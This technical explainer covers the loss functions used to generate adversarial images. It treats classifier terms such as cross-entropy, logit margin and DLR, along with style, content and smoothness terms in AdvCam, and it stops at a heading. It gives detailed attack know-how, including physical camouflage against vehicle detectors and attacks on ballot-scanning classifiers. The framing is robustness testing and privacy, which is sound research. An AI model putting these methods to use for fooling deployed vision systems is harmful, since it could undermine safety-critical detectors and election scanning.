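# Loss functions for generating adversarial images: classifier, style, content, distance and smoothness terms

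## What an adversarial image must satisfy and how one objective expresses it

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as street sign, revolver or minivan. An adversarial image is a picture altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still give the right one. The target model is the classifier that the image is meant to fool. In some work it is an object detector, which also marks where each object is.

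An optimiser usually makes the alterations by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to lower a single number, called the objective or loss function. This objective is a weighted sum of a classifier term and several appearance terms. The classifier term falls as the target model moves towards a wrong answer. The appearance terms penalise the image for looking unnatural, straying from the original or being rough.

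Optimised changes can fool a network at much lower strength than random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, and a network still labelled about half of them correctly. A change optimised against a particular network made it get every digit wrong at about a sixteenth of that strength. The changes to photographs were smaller still, with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale where full brightness is 1. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of these altered photographs "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues also coined the term "adversarial examples". In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) credit Biggio and colleagues with independently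 discovering the gradient-based method in the same year.

Researchers usually build these objectives to test models. A successful attack puts an upper limit on a model's robustness, while a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed this with defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks, which used a better classifier term, succeeded on every image they tried against the defended networks. Tests with tiny pixel changes don't cover things like new paint, wear and decals on real vehicles. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, argue that detectors must withstand plausible changes of that kind too.

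Privacy is the other motive. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) designed a Pikachu logo that made a classifier label a jersey as an Irish terrier. This was meant to illustrate protecting the wearer's identity, though mislabelling a jersey does not by itself hide the person wearing it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses privacy more directly by altering photographs before people post them, so that models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 cannot infer the location. The models then placed fewer than 5% of the photographs to within a kilometre. The objective includes losses on structure and edges so that the altered photographs still look good enough to post.

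### The model's output and the kinds of attack

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a photograph of a street sign produces logits of 4 for "street sign", 3 for "barbershop" and 1 for "mailbox". The probabilities are about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, so the label is "street sign". The margin is the difference between two logits, which is 1 for the top two classes here.

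In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, say "barbershop". An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner regard it as a faster but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, they know everything about the target model, including its trained parameters, and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, they can at most submit images and read the model's outputs. With grey-box access, they have partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks make very strong assumptions, but defend them as a way to test a model against the worst case.

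In a digital setting, the attacker feeds the image file directly to the model. In a physical setting, the model receives only what a camera captures, so the attacker has to print the pattern and put it somewhere. Cameras tend to lose very small changes, so physical attacks need large, visible ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes imperceptible adversarial images from inconspicuous ones. A person may well notice an inconspicuous change, such as a brown stain on a stop sign, but has no reason to find it suspicious. Much of the design of appearance terms depends on which kind of image the attacker wants.

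### From a constraint to a sum

The most natural statement of the problem asks for the closest picture that the model gets wrong. Write x for the original, x′ for the altered picture, C for the label that the model assigns, t for the wrong label the attacker wants and D for some measure of distance. Then the task is to

minimise D(x, x′) subject to C(x′) = t, with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1.

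For an untargeted attack, the condition becomes C(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. A common variant is to find any misclassified picture within a fixed distance budget ε. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that finding the closest misclassified picture is harder but more general, since solving that problem also solves the budget version for every ε.

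The condition on the label is hard to optimise directly because a label has no useful gradient. Optimisers for problems of this size rely on gradients, which give, for each pixel, the rate at which a quantity would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. In the street-sign example, raising the "barbershop" logit from 3 to 3.5 covers half the distance to success, but the label stays "street sign" until the logit passes 4. The gradient of the label is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the point where the label changes, so an optimiser that uses only the label has no direction to follow.

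The remedy has two parts. The first is to replace the label by something smoother that carries the same information. One choice is a function f equal to the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t. It is positive while another class is ahead and negative once t wins. In the example f starts at 1 and drops to 0.5 after the nudge, so the progress that the label concealed now shows up as a number. (Attackers have tried many other forms of f, some of them much worse.) The second part is to stop treating the condition as a hard rule and charge for violating it instead:

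minimise D(x, x′) + c · f(x′), with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1.

This is the penalised form, and c is the weight on the classifier term. In an early version from 2013, Szegedy and colleagues put c on the distance instead. They minimised c · |r| + loss(x + r, t), where r is the change to the picture, and searched over values of c until the model gave the wanted label. Dividing their objective by c gives the penalised form with a weight of 1/c on the classifier term. A large c therefore favours a small change to the picture in the 2013 paper, whereas in Carlini and Wagner it favours getting the wanted label.

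Carlini and Wagner call the sum equivalent to the original problem, in the sense that for some value of c the two share a best solution. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the penalised form gives the exact answer for convex (bowl-shaped) losses but only an approximation for neural networks, which are not convex. Their more cautious account describes practice better, because gradient descent can settle in a minimum that is not the lowest one. Carlini and Wagner restart from several random points for that reason.

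A low value of the sum doesn't prove that the attack succeeded either. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) show that an attacker can maximize a smooth substitute for classification error, such as cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and still produce an image that the model labels correctly. The attacker therefore has to run the finished image through the model and check the label.

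An advantage of writing the problem as one sum is that an attacker can add further criteria to it, as Wiyatno and colleagues observe. Any criterion with a usable gradient will work, such as a measure of colour difference, a comparison of textures or a penalty for speckle.

### One step of the optimiser

The optimiser usually starts from the original picture, sometimes with a little random noise, and repeats the same short routine. For an objective with several terms, each with its own weight, one round goes like this:

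1. Run the current picture x′ through the target model and through any other network that the appearance terms need, and compute the value of every term.
2. Work backwards through the networks to find the gradient of each term with respect to the pixels. The networks' parameters stay fixed. Training a network does the opposite, holding the pictures fixed and changing the parameters.
3. Multiply each gradient by the weight of its term and add the results. Call the total g.
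4. Move each pixel a little way against the total: x′ ← x′ − ηg, where η is the step size.
5. Bring any pixel value that has left the valid range back to the nearest limit.
6. Put back the original pixels wherever the attacker has ruled out changes.

Software normally computes the second and third items in a single calculation, since the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients.

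With the same image and networks, changing the weight on the classifier term can reverse the direction in which a pixel changes. Suppose a pixel has a value of 250 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the step size is 1. The appearance terms have a combined gradient of +2 there, which pushes the pixel darker, and the classifier term has a gradient of −0.01, which pushes it brighter. With a weight of 1,000 on the classifier term, the total is 2 − 10 = −8. The pixel would move to 258, outside the valid range, so the fifth item brings it back to 255. With a weight of 100, the total is 2 − 1 = +1, and the pixel goes down to 249.

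Rony and colleagues say a typical attack takes a few hundred rounds. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 for completeness, although their optimiser had nearly converged within 1,000 in most cases. The last image may not be the best, so Rony and colleagues' algorithm returns the image closest to the original among all those that fooled the model during the run.

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep pixels in range. Clipping after every step, as in the list above, can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because it changes the image without updating the optimiser's state. Clipping inside the objective avoids that problem, but once a pixel is far out of range its gradient is zero, so the optimiser has no signal to bring it back. The third option rewrites each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which can never leave the range, and lets the optimiser change w freely.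 In tests on handwritten digits with their best classifier term, all three methods succeeded every time and the choice made a modest difference to the average distortion, which was 3.41 for clipping after each step, 3.47 for the tanh version and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective.

Image files store whole numbers, but the optimiser works with fractions, so its output must be rounded. Rounding can undo an attack whose changes are very small, as some are. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled a photo classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. When rounding broke an attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this never failed.

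The last item on the list uses a mask M, an array with a 1 for each pixel the attacker may change and a 0 for each pixel that must stay the same. The update is x′ ← M · x′ + (1 − M) · x. Duan and colleagues apply the mask after every step. In one of their examples, the mask allows changes only to the price tag beside a revolver, and the classifier labels the altered image "toilet tissue". Fang and colleagues use the same formula to paste the altered vehicle into the real background just before the image enters the detector.

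### The AdvCam objective

AdvCam, the method that Duan and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a good illustration of how much one sum can hold. It begins with the penalised form, a distance plus λ times a classifier term, and then replaces the distance with three appearance terms:

L = (L_style + L_content + L_smooth) + λ · L_classifier

The style term uses Gram matrices to compare the texture and colour statistics of the altered picture with those of a reference image that the attacker picks, such as a photograph of rust or snow, and penalises the differences. The content term keeps the object recognisable by penalising differences from the original picture in the deep features of a trained network, the feature extractor. The smoothness term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The classifier term falls as the target model's probability for the correct label falls and, in a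 targeted attack, as its probability for the chosen wrong label rises.

No term in this sum directly penalizes the size of the change in pixel values. A large patch of rust can add very little to the loss if it looks like the rust in the reference image and leaves the deep features of the sign roughly intact. This differs from the closest-picture problem and suits inconspicuous images, where the attacker wants a visible change with an innocent explanation. Duan and colleagues kept the other settings constant and varied only λ.

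Their set-up was grey-box. They trained two copies of VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier, separately on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used one copy, the source network, to craft the images and the other as the target. An image therefore had to exploit something the two networks had in common, which is a harder test than fooling the network whose gradients shaped it.

More recent attacks often change something other than the pixels but keep the weighted sum. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists DiffAttack as the first attack to use a diffusion model, a generator that builds pictures by removing noise. DiffAttack combines a classifier loss with two other terms, one of which preserves the picture's structure. Fang and colleagues train an image generator on the sum of structure, style, background and colour terms plus λ times a classifier term.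 Training takes most of the computation, and the trained generator then produces camouflaged vehicles without a separate optimisation for each picture.

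## The classifier term: how the objective rewards a wrong prediction

The classifier term changes the image only through its gradient, and the gradient has two ingredients. The target model supplies one, the gradient of each logit with respect to the pixels. The attacker's formula supplies the other, a coefficient for every class. At each pixel, the gradient of the term is

Σᵢ (coefficient of class i) × (gradient of zᵢ at that pixel)

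The optimiser moves against the gradient, so a positive coefficient lowers a logit and a negative one raises it. The common formulas differ mainly in how these coefficients change between the start of a run and the moment the label flips. If all the coefficients are close to zero, the appearance terms alone determine how the image changes.

### Cross-entropy and the log-probability of the true class

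For a targeted attack, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

−log p_t = −z_t + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient of the cross-entropy term with respect to each logit is p_t − 1 for the target class and pᵢ for every other class. At the start, p_t is close to 0 and the probability of the correct class, p_y, is close to 1, so minimizing the term raises the target's logit and lowers the correct one at nearly full strength. As p_t approaches 1, all the gradients shrink towards zero, which is called saturation. It does little harm here because the attack has already succeeded by then.

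An untargeted attack has no target to raise, so the usual choice is to lower the log-probability of the correct class:

log p_y = z_y − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The coefficient is now 1 − p_y for the correct class and −pᵢ for every other class, so the term saturates when the model is confident in the correct class, which is usually where the attack starts. Suppose a model with three classes gives logits of (10, 0, 0), with the correct class first. Then p_y is about 0.99991, and the coefficient on the correct logit is only about 0.00009. Even a weight of 1,000 raises that to just 0.09, so the attack barely starts. The coefficient grows to 0.013 once the correct logit has dropped to 5, and to 0.21 at 2. If the logits reach (0, 10, 0), it is almost exactly 1, or about 11,000 times its starting value. The label flipped long before that point, but the gradient is now close to its maximum. The term has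 no lower limit, so the optimiser can keep reducing it while making the image look worse.

Duan and colleagues use log p_y for AdvCam's untargeted attacks.

### The logit margin, its cut-off and κ

Carlini and Wagner settled on the logit margin from the street-sign example, with a cut-off added:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − z_t , −κ )

The inner part is the margin, with coefficients of −1 for the target, +1 for the highest-scoring other class and 0 for the rest. These coefficients don't depend on the model's confidence, so they keep their full size even when the logits start at (10, 0, 0). For an untargeted attack, the inner part becomes z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ.

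With κ = 0, the outer maximum sets the classifier term and all its coefficients to zero as soon as the target label has the highest score. Only the appearance terms then act on the image, pulling it back towards the original until another label overtakes the target and the classifier term becomes active again. The image ends up moving back and forth near the boundary between the two labels, where the closest misclassified images lie.

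A larger κ moves the stopping point further past the decision boundary. The target's probability must then be exp(κ) times the runner-up's, so κ = 5 requires a ratio of about 148 to 1. Carlini and Wagner kept κ at 0 for their main attacks. They used high-confidence images to test whether pictures crafted on an undefended network would also fool a defended one. Extra confidence helps there because the two networks' decision boundaries aren't in exactly the same place.

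The margin also has a guarantee that cross-entropy lacks. Robey and colleagues prove that if a misclassified image exists within a fixed distance budget, an attacker who finds the largest possible lead of any wrong class over the correct one within that budget will cause a misclassification. In their counterexample for cross-entropy, the attacker can reach two outcomes. In the first, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over K classes, with the correct class slightly ahead. In the second, the correct class has slightly under one half and a single wrong class has slightly over. With 1,000 classes, log p_y is about −6.9 in the first and −0.69 in the second, so an attacker who minimises log p_y will choose the first, where the label is still correct.

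The guarantee assumes that the optimiser finds the true maximum, so it is weaker in practice. Robey and colleagues' algorithm also takes a lot of computation, because it runs a separate attack towards every wrong class and keeps the one with the largest lead. That means 999 attacks per picture on ImageNet, but only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where the algorithm matched the strongest existing suite of attacks.

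The guarantee covers one picture and one model. The average value of the term is not a fair way to compare models, as Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* for cross-entropy, the margin and related losses. Suppose one model gets every picture right by 0.001 of a logit, whatever the attacker does, while another gets 99% of them wrong by 0.001 and the remaining 1% right by 100. The average lead of the wrong class is −0.001 for the first model and about −1 for the second, so the second appears more robust even though it gets almost every picture wrong. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that cross-entropy ranked in the opposite order to their error under attack. Comparing models therefore requires counting how many pictures each one misclassifies under attack.

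### AdvCam's targeted term

Duan and colleagues call their classifier term cross-entropy, but the targeted version is really a difference of logits. It adds log p_y to the targeted cross-entropy, and the sums over all classes cancel:

−log p_t + log p_y = (−z_t + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) + (z_y − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = z_y − z_t

The coefficients stay at +1 for the correct class, −1 for the target and 0 for every other class throughout the attack, so the term never saturates. A targeted AdvCam attack therefore starts at full strength even on the same picture that the classifier labels with high confidence, where the untargeted attack makes little progress at first.

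It also has no cut-off, so a run can settle only where the appearance terms push back as hard as λ times this constant force, even if a smaller change would have produced the wrong label. The extra change can help in Duan and colleagues' grey-box set-up, where the picture must fool a separately trained copy of the network, but the attacker has no equivalent of κ for setting how much extra is enough.

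The bigger problem is that the term ignores every class except the correct one and the target, so it does nothing to lower the other logits. Suppose the logits for the correct class, the target and a third class go from (6, 1, 0) to (2, 5, 6). The term falls from 5 to −3, but the model now returns the third label and the targeted attack has failed. Carlini and Wagner's margin equals 1 on the new logits because the target is still behind, and minimizing it raises the target logit and lowers the third. Ordinary cross-entropy does nearly the same, with coefficients of −0.73 on the target and +0.72 on the third class. Duan and colleagues note that their method works with other classifier losses, and either the margin or cross-entropy would remove the problem.

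### The difference-of-logits ratio

A weakness of the logit margin is that it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any predicted label, but it makes the margin and its gradient 100 times larger. A weight that suits one model can therefore be far too strong for another, and κ = 5 can be demanding or trivial depending on the model.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed the scale by dividing one gap by another. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is

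DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ is the highest logit and z₍₃₎ the third highest. They maximise it, so an objective that the attacker minimises would use the ratio without the minus sign. For logits of (10, 4, 1), DLR is −6/9, or about −0.67, and it stays the same for (1000, 400, 100). As long as the model is right, DLR lies between −1 and 0.

For logits of (10, 4, 1), the coefficients in the version for minimising are about +0.04 for the correct class, −0.11 for the runner-up and +0.07 for the class in third place. Minimising the term therefore raises the runner-up's logit and lowers the other two. Croce and Hein chose the denominator because it favours images where two classes are nearly level and the third is well behind. As a side effect, the coefficient on the correct logit is exactly zero for logits of (10, 0, 0). Lowering that logit alone leaves the ratio unchanged,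 so the term works by separating the two tied classes.

DLR has no cut-off either, so it keeps pushing the correct class down the ranking after the label flips. The exception is when the correct class ranks third. The numerator and denominator are then equal and the gradient is zero, but an untargeted attack has already succeeded by that point.

The targeted version replaces the numerator with z_y − z_t and the denominator with z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. Its numerator is AdvCam's term, so the loss can also improve while the classifier predicts a third class. This flaw does no harm in Croce and Hein's evaluations, where any wrong label counts as a success.

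They compared the losses on 43 models trained to be robust, with a limit on how far each pixel could move. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With the best version of a standard optimiser, average robust accuracy was 54.84% for cross-entropy, 50.42% for the margin and 50.47% for DLR. With their own optimiser, which adapts its step size, the figures were 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. Cross-entropy was clearly the weakest. DLR and the margin were close on average, but on single models the margin was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. When the limit applied to the total squared change instead, the choice of loss made little difference.

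### Seven functions on handwritten digits

The preference for logits over probabilities goes back to a 2016 comparison by Carlini and Wagner. They tried seven classifier terms on 1,000 handwritten MNIST digits, searching for the best weight c each time. The table gives their results with the tanh method of keeping pixels in range. The "average" columns use a random wrong label as the target, and the last column uses the hardest target for each picture.

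| Classifier term | Average distortion | Average success | Success on hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| Largest other probability minus p_t, cut off at 0 | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| Smoothed version of the same | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| 0.5 − p_t, cut off at 0 | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| Variant of the log-probability of the target | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Logit margin, cut off at 0 | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
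| Smoothed logit margin | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The average distortions include only successful attacks. The 3.22 in the second row is therefore not evidence that the term works well, because the attack failed on more than half of the pictures and the average leaves them out. Among the terms that always succeeded, cross-entropy needed the largest changes, although earlier papers had recommended it most.

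Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by following each function along a straight line from the original picture to the adversarial one. The target's logit rises almost steadily along this line, so its probability p_t follows an S-curve, flat at first and then suddenly steep. A function such as 0.5 − p_t therefore has almost no slope near the original picture, and the weight c must be enormous before the optimiser changes the picture at all. A little further along, the slope increases exponentially while c stays the same, so the classifier term outweighs the distance term. The optimiser then follows the quickest route to the target label, however much that damages the picture.

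They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial one, an increase of roughly half a million times. The average c for 0.5 − p_t was a million. The logit margin changes at a similar rate throughout, so a single value of c can balance it against the distance.

This account fits the three functions that use probabilities directly. It fits cross-entropy less well, though Carlini and Wagner apply it there too, because the slope of −log p_t with respect to the target logit is close to −1 at the start. When one other class dominates, −log p_t is almost the same function as the smoothed logit margin, which needed a distortion of only 3.53. The difference in their results may come from how the software computes the gradient. In magnitude, the slope of −log p_t is the slope of p_t divided by p_t, and these are similarly tiny, so they cancel.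 If the software rounds p_t to zero, or adds a small constant to keep the logarithm finite, they no longer cancel and the computed gradient is near zero.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

Rounding explains why defensive distillation had stopped earlier attacks. The defence divides a network's logits by a constant T during training but not afterwards, so the logits come out about T times larger when the network is in use. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities of all the losing classes usually rounded to 0, and so did the gradient, which left attacks that used cross-entropy with no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by T again before the softmax made one of the older attacks work, but it did not help a simpler one-step attack, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

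Networks can also develop large logits without distillation. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) points out that a network can come to classify its training pictures correctly by enlarging its weights, which also enlarges its logits. Croce and Hein demonstrated how large logits affect an attack by dividing a CIFAR-10 model's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change any of its predicted labels. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. After rescaling, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

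Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, turned this repair into a loss function. Before every step, they divide the logits by the gap between the top two, multiply by a factor t and compute cross-entropy on the result. They treat the gap as a constant when computing the gradient. For logits of (10, 0, 0) and t = 1, the rescaled logits are (1, 0, 0), and the coefficient on the correct logit rises from 0.00009 to about 0.042. An earlier version of the method always used t = 1. Yu and colleagues calculate the t that minimizes rounding error, separately for targeted and untargeted attacks and for before and after the attack succeeds. In this example the best t is about 1.46, which raises the coefficient only slightly more, to 0.046. The gain over t = 1 was also small in their experiments.

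Yu and colleagues tested the losses with 100 optimiser steps each. The results differed most on a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets, which labelled 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its robust accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy, but 45.10% under DLR, 40.07% under the logit margin and 40.12% under the rescaled loss. Most gaps were far smaller, and plain cross-entropy was stronger than both the margin and DLR on all five MNIST models and several others. Yu and colleagues suggest that the margin and DLR lose information by ignoring most of the logits. The rescaled loss uses all of them, and it beat plain cross-entropy on every model but one, where it fell short by 0.01 percentage points.

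These experiments probably understate the problem for a weighted sum. When the change to each pixel is limited, the standard attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of 0.00009 works as well as one of 0.9 until rounding corrupts it. In an objective like AdvCam's, the classifier term's gradient is added to those of the appearance terms at every pixel, and they can outweigh a small classifier gradient long before it rounds to zero.

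Zero gradients can also appear in undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary two-class classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a scanned form was filled in. One picture produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient of cross-entropy was zero. A very similar picture with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still gave a usable gradient. Slightly randomising the starting picture did not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient could vanish again after the first step.

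Two-class models isolate the numerical problem because the gradient of cross-entropy is exactly 1 − p_y times the gradient of the margin. In exact arithmetic, the two gradients therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size. DLR needs a third class for its denominator, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, which is the untargeted logit margin without a cut-off.

On one network, a 20-layer ResNet, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, robust accuracy was 30.4% under cross-entropy and 0% under the reduced DLR. Under cross-entropy, robust accuracy also rose from 16.8% at a limit of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, although a larger limit can only help the attacker. It was still 64.4% when the attacker could set every pixel to any value, and so could replace the picture with an entirely different one. Either pattern is a sign that the attack is failing, and a researcher can check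 for both without knowing the cause. On a linear classifier, where the gradient never vanished on the plain bubbles, the two losses gave identical results.

More tuning can shrink the gap without closing it. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, attacked new versions of several of these models, again with no effective limit on the pixel changes. On a vision transformer called CaiT, cross-entropy still left a robust accuracy of 1.7% after extensive tuning, while the two-class DLR reached 0%. Cross-entropy did reach 0% on the other models listed for this test, including a 20-layer ResNet like the one that had kept a robust accuracy of 64.4% the year before. The training pictures and the attack settings had both changed since then, so the failure seems to depend more on these than on the type of network.

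## The style and content terms: matching texture while keeping the object recognisable

AdvCam's style and content terms both compare images by the features that the feature extractor produces. The extractor can be any public image classifier and need not be the target model.

### From pixels to channels

Each layer of a convolutional network applies a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. A filter slides over the layer's input and produces a high number wherever the local pattern matches it. The map of numbers from one filter is a channel, and each number is an activation. Filters in the first layer take pixels as input and respond to simple features like edges and colours. Filters in later layers take the previous layer's channels as input, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns. Later layers also have more channels, with fewer activations in each. In VGG-19,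 a picture of 224 by 224 pixels produces 64 channels of 50,176 activations each in the first layer, but 512 channels of 196 activations each in the last group of convolutional layers.

The split between style and content comes from art, where Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) used it in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* to repaint photographs in the manner of famous paintings. To find out what each layer of VGG-19 retains, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the layer's activations matched those of a photograph. Matching an early layer reproduced the photograph almost perfectly. With deeper layers, the objects and their arrangement survived but the exact pixel values were lost, so they represented content by the deeper activations, keeping each at its own position.

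For style they threw the positions away. If Fᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at position k, the Gram matrix of a layer has the entries

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix measures how strongly one channel responds over the whole image. The other entries measure how strongly two channels respond in the same places. Images rebuilt from Gram matrices alone reproduced the source's texture, including its colours and local structures, but not the layout of the scene.

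Duan and colleagues use both ideas in AdvCam. With x for the original, x′ for the altered image, xˢ for the style reference and Fₗ for the activations in layer l, the terms are

L_style = Σₗ ‖G(Fₗ(xˢ)) − G(Fₗ(x′))‖²

L_content = Σₗ ‖Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(x′)‖²

where the double bars with a square mean the sum of all squared entries. The style sum runs over all convolutional layers, because different layers capture different styles, and the content sum runs over deeper layers only. That is how Duan and colleagues define the method. For their experiments they refer to the layers of an earlier technique for restyling photographs, so "all" may not describe what they ran. Gatys and colleagues matched style in five layers and content in one.

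Gatys and colleagues also divide each layer's style loss by 4N²M², where N is the number of channels and M the number of positions, but AdvCam's formula has no divisor. For the picture size above, the divisor is 1,024 times larger in the first layer than in the last group. Without it, if activations were about the same size throughout the network, the early layers would dominate the sum and the style term would mostly enforce colour and fine grain.

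### Same texture, different layout

A layer with two channels and four positions is enough to see what each term measures.

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [1, 1, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 1, 1] | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] |
| B | [1, 0, 1, 0] | [0, 1, 0, 1] | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] |
| C | [1, 1, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 0, 0] | [[2, 2], [2, 2]] |

In the original, A, each pattern fills one half, while in B the two patterns alternate. The Gram matrix stays the same, so the style difference between A and B is 0. Four activations have changed by 1, so the squared content difference is 4. Only a content term would therefore pull the pattern back to where it was.

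C's content difference from A is also 4, but its two channels respond in the same places, so the style difference is 8. The texture has changed from red stripes beside rough stripes to stripes that are both red and rough.

If each position counts as one sample, A and B both contain two samples of (1, 0) and two of (0, 1), in different orders. More generally, *Scheduled Style Injection* (2026) reports a proof by Li and colleagues that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to minimising the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions, for the two sets of features. The match is fairly loose, since a Gram matrix records only sums of products. A channel with activations [2, 0, 0, 0] and one with [1, 1, 1, 1] both give a diagonal entry of 4, so the Gram matrix at that layer can't distinguish one strong activation from uniform weak activation.

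A style loss takes less computation if it compares only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. With 512 channels, this replaces 262,144 matrix entries with 1,024 numbers, and according to the survey *Style Transfer* (2025) the results remain perceptually faithful. This simpler loss distinguishes the spot from the wash because their means are 0.5 and 1. It doesn't distinguish A from C, because every channel in the table has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5.

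The style loss must also ignore position when the reference image shows something other than the object. Fang and colleagues take a vehicle's style from another part of the scene or from another picture, so subtracting activations position by position would make no sense. They base their style loss on a variant of LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual distance. To preserve the vehicle's structure, they compare only its brightness with the original, pixel by pixel, which leaves its colours free to change.

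### Why a style term permits large changes

A distance term is zero for the unaltered picture and rises as the picture changes. A style term usually starts high, because a clean sign lacks the texture statistics of rust, and falls as the rust appears. The optimiser would therefore alter the picture considerably even with λ at 0.

The classifier term can then influence the layout, which the style term leaves free. There are six ways to arrange two samples of (1, 0) and two of (0, 1) over four positions, and all six have the same Gram matrix. With 196 positions split evenly between two such samples, there are more than 10⁵⁷ arrangements. Real images have much less freedom, because the same pixels have to satisfy constraints from several layers at once. Still, a patch of rust can take a great many shapes, and the classifier term can favour those that mislead the target model.

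### Style against content inside the mask

The two terms act on the same pixels, and as Gatys and colleagues point out, there is usually no image that satisfies both perfectly. Suppose a layer has one channel and one position, with an activation of 1 in the original and 2 in the style reference. The Gram entries are 1 and 4. If the altered image has activation f, the two terms add up to

(f² − 4)² + (f − 1)²

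which is lowest at about f = 1.94, very close to the reference. Multiplying the content term by 10 moves the lowest point to about 1.52. Neither value matches the original or the reference.

For whole pictures, Gatys and colleagues gave style 1,000 or 10,000 times the weight of content. Emphasising style strongly produced a texture with hardly anything left of the photograph, while emphasising content strongly kept the photograph clear but matched the painting's style less closely.

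In AdvCam, the trade-off between the style and content terms applies only inside the mask. If the Gram matrix covers the whole image, the frozen pixels outside the mask contribute a fixed amount to it. When those pixels contain none of the reference style, the optimiser can lower the loss by exaggerating the style inside the mask. Computing the Gram matrix over the masked region alone avoids this.

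Duan and colleagues treat the content term as optional when the region is small and contains nothing in particular. In some of their examples, the mask leaves out the main object, so its pixels stay unchanged and a content term has little to preserve. They added flowers behind a Blenheim spaniel, and the classifier labelled the picture "bearskin". They also altered posters on a wall behind a parked minivan, and the classifier labelled that picture "traffic light". The content term matters much more when the mask covers lettering or a symbol that people need to read.

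The paper's evidence on the separate terms is a figure with three groups of example pictures, made with and without the content and smoothness terms at λ = 2,000. The content term helped to preserve a traffic sign but improved a table lamp only slightly, probably because a sign is recognisable from the markings on its surface and a lamp from its outline. The figure includes no measurements, such as success rates for each version of the loss or ratings from viewers. With so few pictures and a single λ, it illustrates what the content term can do but doesn't establish how often the term is worth including.

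### Texture that changes the label by itself

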